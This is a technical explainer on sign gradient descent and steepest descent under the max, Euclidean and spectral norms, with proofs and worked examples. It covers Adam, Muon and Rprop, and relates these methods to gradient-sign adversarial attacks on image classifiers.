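# Sign gradient descent, the max norm, and gradient-sign attacks

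## Background: gradients, norms, and the difference between weights and inputs

Sign gradient descent trains a machine-learning model by moving each of its adjustable numbers by the same amount at every step, up or down, whichever lowers the model's error. It uses the sign of each entry of the gradient and ignores its size. The same rule becomes a standard attack on a trained model when an attacker applies it to the input instead of the adjustable numbers and moves in the direction that raises the error. In both uses, the natural measure of a step is the largest change to any single number, called the max norm or $\ell_\infty$ norm. Since training and attack can share a rule and a measure of size, it is reasonable to ask whether the choice of training method affects how well a model resists the attack.

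### Weights and inputs

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a picture, and returns a score for each possible label. For a picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, $x$ is a list of 784 pixel intensities, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights $w$ are the adjustable numbers that determine how the model turns pixels into scores. There are usually far more weights than pixels. *signSGD* (Bernstein, Wang and colleagues, 2018) already put the common number of weights in modern networks above $10^8$.

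The loss $L(w, x, y)$ is a single number that measures how badly the model does on input $x$ when the correct label is $y$. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. This loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

A partial derivative is the rate at which the loss changes when one number changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the vector of all these rates. The loss $L$ depends on both the weights $w$ and the input $x$, so it has two gradients. The weight gradient $\nabla_w L$ has one entry per weight, and the input gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel. Backpropagation, the usual algorithm for computing gradients in a neural network, applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the loss back to the first layer. One more application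 of the chain rule then gives the gradient at the pixels, so computing the input gradient as well takes little extra computation.

A model with two weights and two inputs shows the difference. Its score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, which equals $-1$ when $w = (2, -1)$ and $x = (1, 3)$. The gradient of the score with respect to $w$ is $x = (1, 3)$, and the gradient with respect to $x$ is $w = (2, -1)$. Raising $w_2$ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, while raising $x_2$ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1. The two gradients of the same score can therefore differ in size and even in the signs of their entries.

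For a small step $d$ in the weights, the gradient predicts the new loss:

$$L(w + d) \approx L(w) + \langle \nabla_w L, d \rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The formula is the linear approximation of the loss, and it also holds for a small step in the input, with $\nabla_x L$ in place of $\nabla_w L$.

Training holds the data fixed and searches over $w$. Given $n$ examples with their labels, it looks for

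$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(w, x_i, y_i).$$

An attack holds $w$ fixed and searches over a change $\delta$ to one input, within some permitted set $\Delta$ of small changes:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(w, x + \delta, y).$$

*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of university lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), presents the two problems side by side in this way. Mądry and Kolter's tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the loss is differentiable in both arguments, so the gradient method that finds good weights can also find a bad $\delta$.

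Training averages the loss over many examples and usually lets the weights move as far as they need to, whereas an attacker works on one input and must stay close to it. Training also changes the model permanently, while an attack leaves the weights unchanged, so later inputs are processed by the same model. To compute $\nabla_x L$ directly, the attacker needs access to the weights. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) uses the usual term for this, a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the adversary has little or no such access and may have to learn about the model through queries. The paper also distinguishes evasion, which targets a finished model in use, from poisoning, which tampers with the training data. Gradient-sign attacks are evasion attacks.

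### Three norms and their duals

"Small" has no meaning for a vector until someone chooses a norm, a rule that assigns the vector a size. Three norms matter here. For a vector $v$ with entries $v_1, \dots, v_d$ they are

$$\|v\|_1 = \sum_i |v_i|, \qquad \|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|.$$

The $\ell_1$ norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. The vector $(3, -4)$ has $\ell_1$ norm 7, $\ell_2$ norm 5 and $\ell_\infty$ norm 4.

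The unit ball of a norm is the set of all vectors whose norm is at most one. In two dimensions, the $\ell_1$ ball is a diamond with corners at $(\pm 1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 1)$, the $\ell_2$ ball is a disc of radius one, and the $\ell_\infty$ ball is a square with corners at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. The diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square, and all three boundaries meet at the diamond's corners.

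The three shapes differ much more in many dimensions than in the plane. Take a vector with 784 entries, all equal to 1. Its $\ell_\infty$ norm is 1, its $\ell_2$ norm is 28 and its $\ell_1$ norm is 784. A vector with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere has size 1 under all three. Changing more coordinates by the same amount therefore doesn't increase the max norm, but it increases the $\ell_1$ norm in proportion to the number of coordinates changed. The Euclidean norm grows too, but more slowly.

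Every norm has a partner, its dual norm. Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, define it as

$$\|z\|_* = \max_{\|v\| \le 1} \langle z, v \rangle,$$

the largest inner product that $z$ can have with any vector in the unit ball of the original norm. The vector $(3, -4)$ shows how the partners pair off. Its largest inner product with a point of the square is 7, which is its $\ell_1$ norm. With a point of the diamond the largest value is 4, its $\ell_\infty$ norm, and with a point of the disc it is 5, its $\ell_2$ norm again. The same holds for every vector: $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are dual to each other, and $\ell_2$ is dual to itself.

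Hölder's inequality follows from the definition. In words, the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the size of one of them under some norm times the size of the other under the dual norm. In symbols,

$$|\langle u, v \rangle| \le \|u\|_* \, \|v\|, \qquad \text{and in particular} \qquad |\langle u, v \rangle| \le \|u\|_1 \, \|v\|_\infty.$$

When both norms are Euclidean, this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. More generally, the $\ell_p$ norm, defined for every $p \ge 1$, is dual to the $\ell_q$ norm when $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The pair $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ is the extreme case.

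In the linear approximation above, the predicted change in the loss is the inner product of the gradient and the step, so Hölder's inequality limits its size. If the gradient is $(3, -4)$ and no coordinate may move by more than 0.1, the linear approximation cannot rise or fall by more than $7 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. *Steepest Descent and Descent Lemmas* (2026), a set of lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), builds a general theory of descent methods by measuring the step in one norm and the gradient in the dual norm.

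### Gradient descent, batches and momentum

Gradient descent repeats one update,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w L(w),$$

where $L(w)$ is the average loss over the training data and $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. If $\eta$ is too small, training takes too many steps. If it is too large, the weights jump back and forth across a minimum and the loss may never settle.

Computing the exact gradient takes a pass over the whole data set. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates it on a small batch of examples instead, so each step is cheap but noisy. Momentum smooths the noise out. The optimiser keeps a running average of recent gradients, $m \leftarrow \beta m + (1 - \beta) g$, where $g$ is the latest estimate and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1, and then steps along $m$ rather than $g$. (Some versions omit the factor $1 - \beta$, which only rescales the step if $\beta$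 and $\eta$ stay constant.)

Textbooks often describe the negative gradient as the direction of steepest descent. Davenport and Romberg (2026), in course notes from Georgia Tech, add the necessary qualification, which is that "steepest" here is relative to the Euclidean norm. Steepest descent under a norm means the step that lowers the linear approximation of the loss most for its size in that norm, and a different norm generally gives a different step. Under the $\ell_1$ norm the result is coordinate descent, which changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient entry. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm it is sign descent:

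$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_w L(w)).$$

The sign function replaces each entry with $+1$ if it is positive, $-1$ if it is negative, and $0$ if it is zero. Balles and colleagues use the name signGD when the gradient is exact and signSGD when it is an estimate from a batch.

### Adversarial perturbations and the budget

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a picture of a panda. The network classifies the original correctly but misclassifies the altered copy, although the two may look identical to a person. The attacker computes the change from the model, usually using $\nabla_x L$, rather than adding random noise.

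Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation, in the $\ell_2$ norm, that would make the network output it, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Most later work instead fixes a limit on the perturbation, the budget $\epsilon$, and looks for the most damaging $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. A fixed budget makes models easier to compare, because an experimenter can test them under the same limit and count how often each one fails.

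For images, the most common limit is that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, so $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$ for every $i$. Equivalently, the largest $|\delta_i|$ is at most $\epsilon$, which is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The permitted inputs form a box around $x$, the many-dimensional version of a square, and the attacker may change every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ at once.

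Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give a reason to limit the size of each entry of $\delta$. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels of brightness and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the full range. If every entry of $\delta$ is below that precision, the file format would discard the difference, so a sensible classifier should not respond to it. The max norm suits this argument because it limits the change to each pixel separately, regardless of how many pixels there are. A perturbation of fixed Euclidean length could instead be concentrated in a few pixels and change them visibly.

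The storage argument justifies only very small budgets, but researchers often allow larger ones. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argued that the pixels there encode little more than ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits after changes of that size. That judgement is about one data set and would be hard to defend for colour photographs.

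The max norm is also only a rough measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but a pixel on a sharp edge may go from black to white, which makes the max norm of the change nearly as large as it can be. Mądry and colleagues list small rotations and translations among the natural changes that norm limits miss, and they treat the choice of permitted set as dependent on the problem. The $\ell_\infty$ box has remained a standard choice partly because it is easy to state and to compute with.

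### A short history of the sign rule

Training on gradient signs predates modern deep learning. In 1993 Riedmiller and Braun introduced Rprop, short for resilient propagation, in *A Direct Adaptive Method for Faster Backpropagation Learning*. They argued that the size of a derivative is a poor guide to how far a weight should move. In the networks of the time, derivatives shrank exponentially with distance from the output layer, so weights near the input hardly learned. Rprop uses only the sign of the derivative. Each weight has its own step size, which grows by a factor of 1.2 while the sign stays the same and halves when it flips, since a flip suggests that the last step jumped over a minimum. Rprop is related to sign descent but not identical to it, because different weights can take steps of different sizes. Bernstein and colleagues trace two later optimisers, RMSprop (2012) and Adam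 (2015), back to Rprop.

In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues applied the sign rule to the input and named the method the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single step on the pixels, in the direction that raises the loss. They wanted a fast method because Szegedy and colleagues had found each adversarial example by running a numerical optimiser, which was too slow to generate new examples throughout training.

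Bernstein and colleagues named signSGD in 2018. Their motive was to reduce communication between machines that train one model together. These machines must keep exchanging gradients, and sending only the sign cuts each entry from 32 bits to one. Their paper also covers a version with momentum, which they call Signum. They note that with exact gradients the method is the classical steepest descent algorithm under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and they cite a 2004 textbook for it. They contributed a convergence analysis for noisy gradients on the non-convex losses of deep learning. Two years later Balles and colleagues argued that the max norm is the more natural basis for such an analysis. *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) continues the theoretical work and relies on lower bounds in the $\ell_1$ norm.

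Notation varies across these papers. Bernstein and colleagues, like most writers on optimisation, use $x$ for the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues use $\eta$ for the perturbation, but this report uses $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\eta$ for the optimiser's step size.

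## Why the sign of the gradient is the steepest direction under the max norm

Sign descent moves every weight with a nonzero derivative by the same amount, however small the derivative, because the max norm limits each weight's change separately. Moving one weight less would not let another move farther, and would only reduce the predicted drop in the loss.

### The proof

Let $g = \nabla_w L$ be the gradient at the current weights, with $d$ entries, and let $v$ be the step. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will change by $\langle g, v \rangle$. The steepest step under the max norm therefore solves

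$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \langle g, v \rangle.$$

The constraint, $|v_i| \le \eta$ for every $i$, ties no entry to any other, and the inner product has one term per coordinate. The problem therefore splits into $d$ separate problems:

$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty \le \eta} \langle g, v \rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \; \min_{|v_i| \le \eta} g_i v_i.$$

As a function of $v_i$, each term $g_i v_i$ is a straight line over the interval from $-\eta$ to $\eta$, so it has a minimum at one end. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $v_i = -\eta$. If $g_i$ is negative, it is $v_i = +\eta$. In both cases $v_i = -\eta \, \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, and the term equals $-\eta |g_i|$. If $g_i = 0$, the term is zero for any $v_i$, and $v_i = 0$ will do. Adding up the coordinates gives

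$$v = -\eta \, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \langle g, v \rangle = -\eta \sum_i |g_i| = -\eta \, \|g\|_1.$$

The predicted drop is $\eta$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. By Hölder's inequality, no permitted step can do better.

Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues (2025) derive the rule this way in *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* and point out that $\eta$ is both the step size and the radius of the region in which the method relies on the linear approximation. Reversing the step gives the largest predicted rise, and gradient-sign attacks apply this reversed step to pixels.

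### A worked example

If the gradient is $g = (3, -1, 0.5)$ and each entry of the step can be at most 0.1 in size, the sign step is $(-0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$. To first order, this step lowers the function by $0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45$.

The ordinary gradient step, rescaled so that its largest entry also has size 0.1, is $-g/30 \approx (-0.1, 0.033, -0.017)$. Its predicted drop is $(9 + 1 + 0.25)/30 \approx 0.342$. Both steps move the first weight by the full 0.1, so the whole difference in predicted drop comes from the second and third weights, which the gradient step moves by only a third and a sixth of the limit.

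The rescaled gradient step does better if we instead compare the predicted drop per unit of Euclidean length. The sign step has length $0.1\sqrt{3} \approx 0.173$, so its predicted drop is 2.60 per unit. The rescaled gradient step is shorter, at about 0.107, and its predicted drop is 3.20 per unit.

With many weights, the gap under the max norm can be much wider. Suppose a gradient has one entry of 1 and 10,000 entries of 0.01. If the largest change to any weight is fixed at $\eta$, the sign step predicts a drop of $101\eta$ and the gradient step only $2\eta$. Both figures come from the linear approximation, which may no longer hold when 10,001 weights move at once.

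### The Euclidean and $\ell_1$ cases

Under a Euclidean limit, $\|v\|_2 \le \eta$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\langle g, v \rangle \ge -\eta \|g\|_2$. Equality holds only when $v$ points directly opposite to $g$ and has length $\eta$. The steepest step is therefore

$$v = -\eta \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2},$$

a gradient step with its length fixed at $\eta$. The coordinates now compete, because a larger move in one leaves less length for the others.

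Under the $\ell_1$ limit the competition is stricter. The absolute changes must sum to at most $\eta$, and each unit of movement on coordinate $i$ lowers the predicted loss by at most $|g_i|$. The whole allowance should therefore go to the coordinate $k$ with the largest gradient entry:

$$v = -\eta \, \mathrm{sign}(g_k) \, e_k, \qquad \langle g, v \rangle = -\eta \, \|g\|_\infty,$$

where $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. This is coordinate descent. For $g = (3, -1, 0.5)$, the three steps compare as follows.

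| Step | Drop per unit of max norm | Drop per unit of Euclidean length | Drop per unit of $\ell_1$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 4.50 | 2.60 | 1.50 |
| Gradient step | 3.42 | 3.20 | 2.28 |
| Largest coordinate only | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Each step has the largest drop in the column for its own norm, and that drop is the dual norm of $g$. "Steepest" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a norm. Bernstein and Newhouse (2025) argue more abstractly in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* that a gradient is a dual vector, and that an optimiser should map it into the space of the weights before subtracting it from them. A gradient entry is a rate of change in loss per unit of weight, which is a different kind of quantity from a weight. The norm determines how to convert the gradient into a change in the weights.

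### The penalised form

An optimiser can also do without a fixed limit and add a penalty that grows with the step:

$$\min_v \; \langle g, v \rangle + \frac{L_\infty}{2} \, \|v\|_\infty^2.$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the smoothness constant for the max norm, which bounds how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. Balles and colleagues show that, with this constant, the current loss plus the expression is an upper bound on the loss after the step.

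The solution takes two stages. First fix the size of the step at $\|v\|_\infty = r$. The penalty is then constant, and by the proof above the best step of that size is $-r \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$. What remains is a parabola in $r$,

$$-r \, \|g\|_1 + \frac{L_\infty}{2} r^2,$$

with its lowest point at $r = \|g\|_1 / L_\infty$. Hence

$$v = -\frac{\|g\|_1}{L_\infty} \, \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

*Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) proves that the two stages work for any norm. For a given gradient, the norm alone determines the direction, and the length is the dual norm of the gradient divided by the smoothness constant. In the table below, $L_2$ and $L_1$ are the smoothness constants for the other two norms.

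| Norm of the step | Dual norm | Step with a fixed limit $\eta$ | Step with a penalty | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $-\eta \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$ | $-\frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{L_\infty} \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$ | sign descent |
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ | $-\eta \, g / \lVert g\rVert_2$ | $-g / L_2$ | gradient descent |
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | $-\eta \, \mathrm{sign}(g_k) \, e_k$ | $-(g_k / L_1) \, e_k$ | coordinate descent |

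The two forms give steps in the same direction that differ only in length. In the worked example, $L_\infty = 45$ makes the penalised step 0.1 per weight, the same as the fixed limit. If the gradient then shrinks tenfold, the penalised step shrinks to 0.01, while the fixed-limit step stays at 0.1. The penalised form therefore takes smaller steps automatically near a minimum, but the fixed-limit form settles only if its step size is reduced over time.

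Neural-network training nevertheless almost always drops the factor $\|g\|_1$. Balles and colleagues list several possible reasons. The optimiser only has a gradient estimate from a batch, and the estimate's $\ell_1$ norm may be far from that of the true gradient. (Noise raises the norm on average, because the average absolute value of a noisy entry is at least the absolute value of its average, and the excess adds up over millions of weights.) Noisy training needs a decreasing step size anyway, so a hand-tuned schedule can absorb the factor. Steps of fixed length may also move away faster from saddle points, where the gradient is small but the loss can still fall. The scaled version does work well with exact gradients on smooth convex problems, and researchers have used it to solve maximum-flow problems on graphs.

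### Zero entries and ties

When $g_i = 0$, any value of $v_i$ between $-\eta$ and $\eta$ is optimal, so setting $v_i = 0$, as the sign function does, is only a convention. In the plane, the linear approximation normally has its minimum at one corner of the square. If one gradient entry is zero, every point along one side minimizes it.

A gradient entry can be exactly zero. The derivative for a first-layer weight is the pixel it multiplies times a factor from the later layers, so it is zero if that pixel is black in every picture of the batch. The $\ell_1$ case has a similar ambiguity when two coordinates tie for the largest gradient entry, because the optimiser may divide the step between them in any proportion. Under the Euclidean norm, the step is unique unless the whole gradient is zero.

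Leplat and colleagues keep the full set of optimal choices and study the limit of very small steps, in which the weights move continuously. The loss then falls at a rate of exactly $\|g\|_1$, whichever optimal velocity each coordinate takes. This freedom is useful because a weight whose derivative has reached zero may need some velocity between $-1$ and $1$ to keep the derivative there while other weights move. With finite steps, sign descent seldom makes a derivative exactly zero, and the derivative jumps back and forth across zero instead. One of their remedies sets a coordinate's movement to zero immediately after its derivative changes sign. Rprop addresses the same problem by halving the step after a sign change.

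### Dependence on the axes

The largest entry of a vector depends on the axes used to describe it, and its Euclidean length does not. The sign step inherits this dependence. Take two weights with gradient $g = (2, 1)$, for which the sign step is $-\eta(1, 1)$. Now describe the same weights along axes turned by 45 degrees, in the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The gradient's entries along these axes are $3/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the sign step moves by $-\eta$ along one and $+\eta$ along the other. Back in the original coordinates, the step is

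$$-\eta \, \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} + \eta \, \frac{(-1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = -\eta \, (\sqrt{2}, \, 0).$$

The second weight no longer moves at all. The gradient step is $-\eta(2, 1)$ in both descriptions.

Suppose we change coordinates from $w$ to $Rw$, where $R$ is a rotation matrix. The gradient $g$ becomes $Rg$. A gradient step in the new coordinates is $-\eta Rg$, and rotating it back gives $-\eta R^\top R g = -\eta g$, the same step as in the original coordinates. A sign step rotated back is $-\eta R^\top \mathrm{sign}(Rg)$, which usually differs from $-\eta \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$. The two agree for every gradient only when $R$ just reorders the axes or reverses some of them, because those are the only rotations that map the box $\|v\|_\infty \le \eta$ onto itself.

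The choice of axes matters in real training, at least for Adam, a close relative of sign descent. Adam divides a running average of each gradient entry by a running estimate of that entry's size, so it also depends on the axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues trained networks with Adam while randomly rotating the space of weights. Rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model and by 96% for a small vision transformer. It hardly affected ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier. Rotations among the weights leading into a single neuron did no significant harm, and the language model trained faster with a set of axes computed from the gradient matrices than with the standard ones. The standard axes therefore seem to carry some useful structure in transformers,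 but they aren't the best available. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) finds a similar sensitivity when the data are rotated instead of the weights.

### Weight matrices and the spectral norm

The weights of a neural network are not really one long list. Most of them sit in matrices, and a layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix $W$. A natural way to measure a change to $W$ is by how much it can change the layer's output. An operator norm does this, once someone has chosen a norm for the inputs and another for the outputs:

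$$\|W\|_{\alpha \to \beta} = \max_{x \ne 0} \frac{\|Wx\|_\beta}{\|x\|_\alpha}.$$

Measure inputs in the $\ell_1$ norm and outputs in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Output $i$ is $\sum_j W_{ij} x_j$, which Hölder's inequality bounds by $\max_j |W_{ij}|$ times $\|x\|_1$. An input with a single 1 in the position of the largest entry reaches the bound. Hence

$$\|W\|_{\ell_1 \to \ell_\infty} = \max_{i,j} |W_{ij}|.$$

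The largest entry of a matrix is thus an operator norm. The largest entry in the whole network is the maximum of these norms over all layers, so sign descent is also steepest descent under a norm that takes the layers into account. In *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, Bernstein and Newhouse think this better explains why sign methods suit neural networks, and treat the link to the max norm over one flat list of weights as a coincidence. They also ask why anyone should prefer this pair of norms.

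The obvious alternative is to measure inputs and outputs by Euclidean length. The operator norm is then the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. To find the steepest step, write the gradient matrix in its singular value decomposition,

$$G = U \Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the $v_i$ are too, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ are non-negative. For a step $D$, the predicted change in the loss is

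$$\langle G, D \rangle = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i^\top D v_i.$$

If the spectral norm of $D$ is at most $\eta$, each factor $u_i^\top D v_i$ lies between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. Choosing $D = -\eta \, U V^\top$ makes every factor equal $-\eta$. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (Apte, Deshpande et al., 2026) gives essentially this derivation. The argument is the same as for the sign step, with singular directions in place of coordinates. The orthogonalised step $UV^\top$ sets every non-zero singular value to 1, just as the sign step sets the magnitude of every non-zero entry to 1. The predicted drop is $\eta \sum_i \sigma_i$, where the sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm, the dual of the spectral norm. The solution is unique only if $G$ has full rank, because a zero singular value leaves the same freedom as a zero gradient entry.

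A small matrix shows that the two steps can differ. Let

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has singular values 4 and 2. The sign step with $\eta = 0.1$ lowers all four entries by 0.1 and predicts a drop of 0.8. For this matrix $UV^\top$ is the identity, so the orthogonalised step lowers only the two diagonal entries and predicts 0.6. But the sign step has spectral norm 0.2. Halved to meet a spectral limit of 0.1, it predicts a drop of only 0.4.

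Bernstein and Newhouse support using the spectral norm with a bound for the simplest case, a linear model with squared loss. The loss after a step is at most its linear approximation plus a multiple of the squared spectral norm of the step, so the penalised form of steepest descent minimises an upper bound on the loss. For deep networks, the argument needs much more advanced mathematics.

Their 2024 paper applies the result to an optimiser called Shampoo, which reduces to the orthogonalised step when it keeps no history of past gradients. The better-known application is Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced for the hidden layers of neural networks. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient matrix and orthogonalises that. A full singular value decomposition at every step would cost too much, so it uses a few rounds of a Newton–Schulz iteration. The basic version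 divides the matrix by the Euclidean length of its entries, which brings every singular value to at most 1, and then repeats

$$X \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2} X - \tfrac{1}{2} X X^\top X.$$

Each round replaces a singular value $s$ with $\tfrac{3}{2}s - \tfrac{1}{2}s^3$ and leaves the singular directions unchanged. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

In practice, Muon also differs from the textbook step in other ways. It updates only the hidden weight matrices, and Adam usually updates the remaining parameters. *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw, Modi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this combination is still steepest descent with a fixed limit, under a norm that takes the largest of the spectral norms and a weighted max norm. Like sign descent, Muon drops the dual-norm factor. The version in the PyTorch software library scales the step by the shape of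 the matrix instead.

Crawshaw and colleagues also tried restoring the factor. On a 124-million-parameter language model, their penalised variant, MuonMax, ended with a loss of 3.79, against 3.60 for the standard combination. When they capped the step using a known lower bound for the loss, MuonMax reached 3.58 and the standard combination 3.55. On a 774-million-parameter model, capped MuonMax reached the lowest loss of the four methods they tested and worked across a far wider range of step sizes. The variants differ in their norms as well as their scaling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the factor, but it suggests that the main problem with the scaling is overlong steps.

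The spectral norm also removes much of the dependence on axes, since rotating a layer's inputs or outputs doesn't change the norm. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested whether dependence on the axes affects the solution an optimiser finds. The task was to recover a hidden 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3, as a product of two factors, from too few measurements to determine it. Rotating both factors together leaves the product, and so the loss, unchanged. Four optimisers whose steps rotate with the factors, including gradient descent and Muon, recovered the matrix better than five that work entry by entry, including signSGD with momentum. The margin was thin, as the worst run in the first group had a relative error of 0.313 and the best run in the second had 0.337. SignSGD with momentum also recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its step size decayed slowly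 enough, so dependence on the axes does not rule out a good solution.

Muon's step is the steepest direction under the spectral norm. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) reports that updates with random or even inverted singular values work just as well. If that result holds up, being steepest under the spectral norm can't be the main reason Muon trains well.

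## Sign descent as a training method, and how close Adam comes to it

Of all steps with a given max norm, the sign step gives the largest predicted drop in the loss. But the prediction uses a linear approximation, and the true loss may curve upwards along the step, so a step that is too long can raise the loss. The length at which this happens depends on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

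### The guaranteed drop

The loss is smooth under the max norm, with constant $L_\infty$, if for all weights $w$ and $w'$

$$\|\nabla L(w') - \nabla L(w)\|_1 \le L_\infty \, \|w' - w\|_\infty.$$

The condition measures the change in the weights in the max norm and the change in the gradient in the dual norm. For example, if no weight moves by more than 0.01, the absolute changes in the gradient's entries add up to at most $0.01 \, L_\infty$.

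Let $g$ be the gradient at $w$ and $v$ the step. Along the straight path from $w$ to $w + v$, the loss changes at the rate $\langle \nabla L(w + \tau v), v \rangle$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1. Separating out the starting gradient gives

$$L(w + v) = L(w) + \langle g, v \rangle + \int_0^1 \langle \nabla L(w + \tau v) - g, \, v \rangle \, d\tau.$$

By Hölder's inequality, the integrand is at most $\|\nabla L(w + \tau v) - g\|_1 \, \|v\|_\infty$, and by smoothness that is at most $\tau L_\infty \|v\|_\infty^2$. The integral of $\tau$ is one half, so

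$$L(w + v) \le L(w) + \langle g, v \rangle + \frac{L_\infty}{2} \|v\|_\infty^2.$$

For the sign step $v = -\eta \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$, the bound becomes

$$L(w - \eta \, \mathrm{sign}(g)) \le L(w) - \eta \|g\|_1 + \frac{L_\infty}{2} \eta^2.$$

The true loss therefore falls whenever $\eta$ is below $2\|g\|_1 / L_\infty$. The guarantee is largest halfway along that range, at $\eta = \|g\|_1 / L_\infty$, which is the step of the penalised form. There the loss falls by at least

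$$\frac{\|g\|_1^2}{2 L_\infty}.$$

The same argument with Euclidean norms shows that a gradient step $-g/L_2$ lowers the loss by at least $\|g\|_2^2 / (2L_2)$. Balles and colleagues prove both results as cases of one lemma that holds for any norm. Repeating the step drives the gradient towards zero, because the total drop can't exceed the gap between the initial loss and its lowest possible value. Over $T$ steps of sign descent, the average of $\|g\|_1^2$ is at most $2L_\infty/T$ times that gap. On a non-convex loss this leads to a stationary point, which need not be a minimum.

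The losses of neural networks may have no finite upper bound on their curvature that holds everywhere, so Balles and colleagues also study a weaker condition, which lets the curvature grow with the gradient. The best step length is then roughly $\|g\|_1 / (A + B\|g\|_1)$ for two constants $A$ and $B$. It hardly changes while the gradient is large and shrinks only near a stationary point, which may be another reason why sign steps of fixed length work in practice.

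### Where sign descent beats gradient descent

The numerator and denominator in sign descent's guarantee are both at least as large as those in gradient descent's, since $\|g\|_1 \geq \|g\|_2$ and $L_\infty \geq L_2$. With $d$ weights, each can be larger by a factor of up to $d$, so which method has the better guarantee depends on the loss.

The constants come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. $L_2$ is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, taken over all $w$. $L_\infty$ is the largest value of $\|Hx\|_1$ over all $x$ whose entries lie between $-1$ and $1$. For a diagonal Hessian with non-negative entries, $L_\infty$ is the sum of the entries. A sign step moves along every axis at once, so the curvature along all of them limits its length, while a gradient step only has to be short enough for the sharpest direction.

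If the Hessian is $\mathrm{diag}(100, 1, 1, 1)$ and the gradient is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, then $\|g\|_1 = 4$ and $L_\infty = 103$, so sign descent has a guaranteed drop of $16/206 \approx 0.078$. For gradient descent, $\|g\|_2^2 = 4$ and $L_2 = 100$, which gives $4/200 = 0.02$. The sharp direction limits the gradient step to 0.01 in every weight, while the sign step moves every weight by 0.039 and makes more progress along the three flat directions.

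If the Hessian is the identity and the gradient is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, the guarantee is $1/(2 \times 4) = 0.125$ for sign descent and $1/2 = 0.5$ for gradient descent. Gradient descent has the better guarantee here because the curvature is the same in every direction and only one weight has a nonzero gradient.

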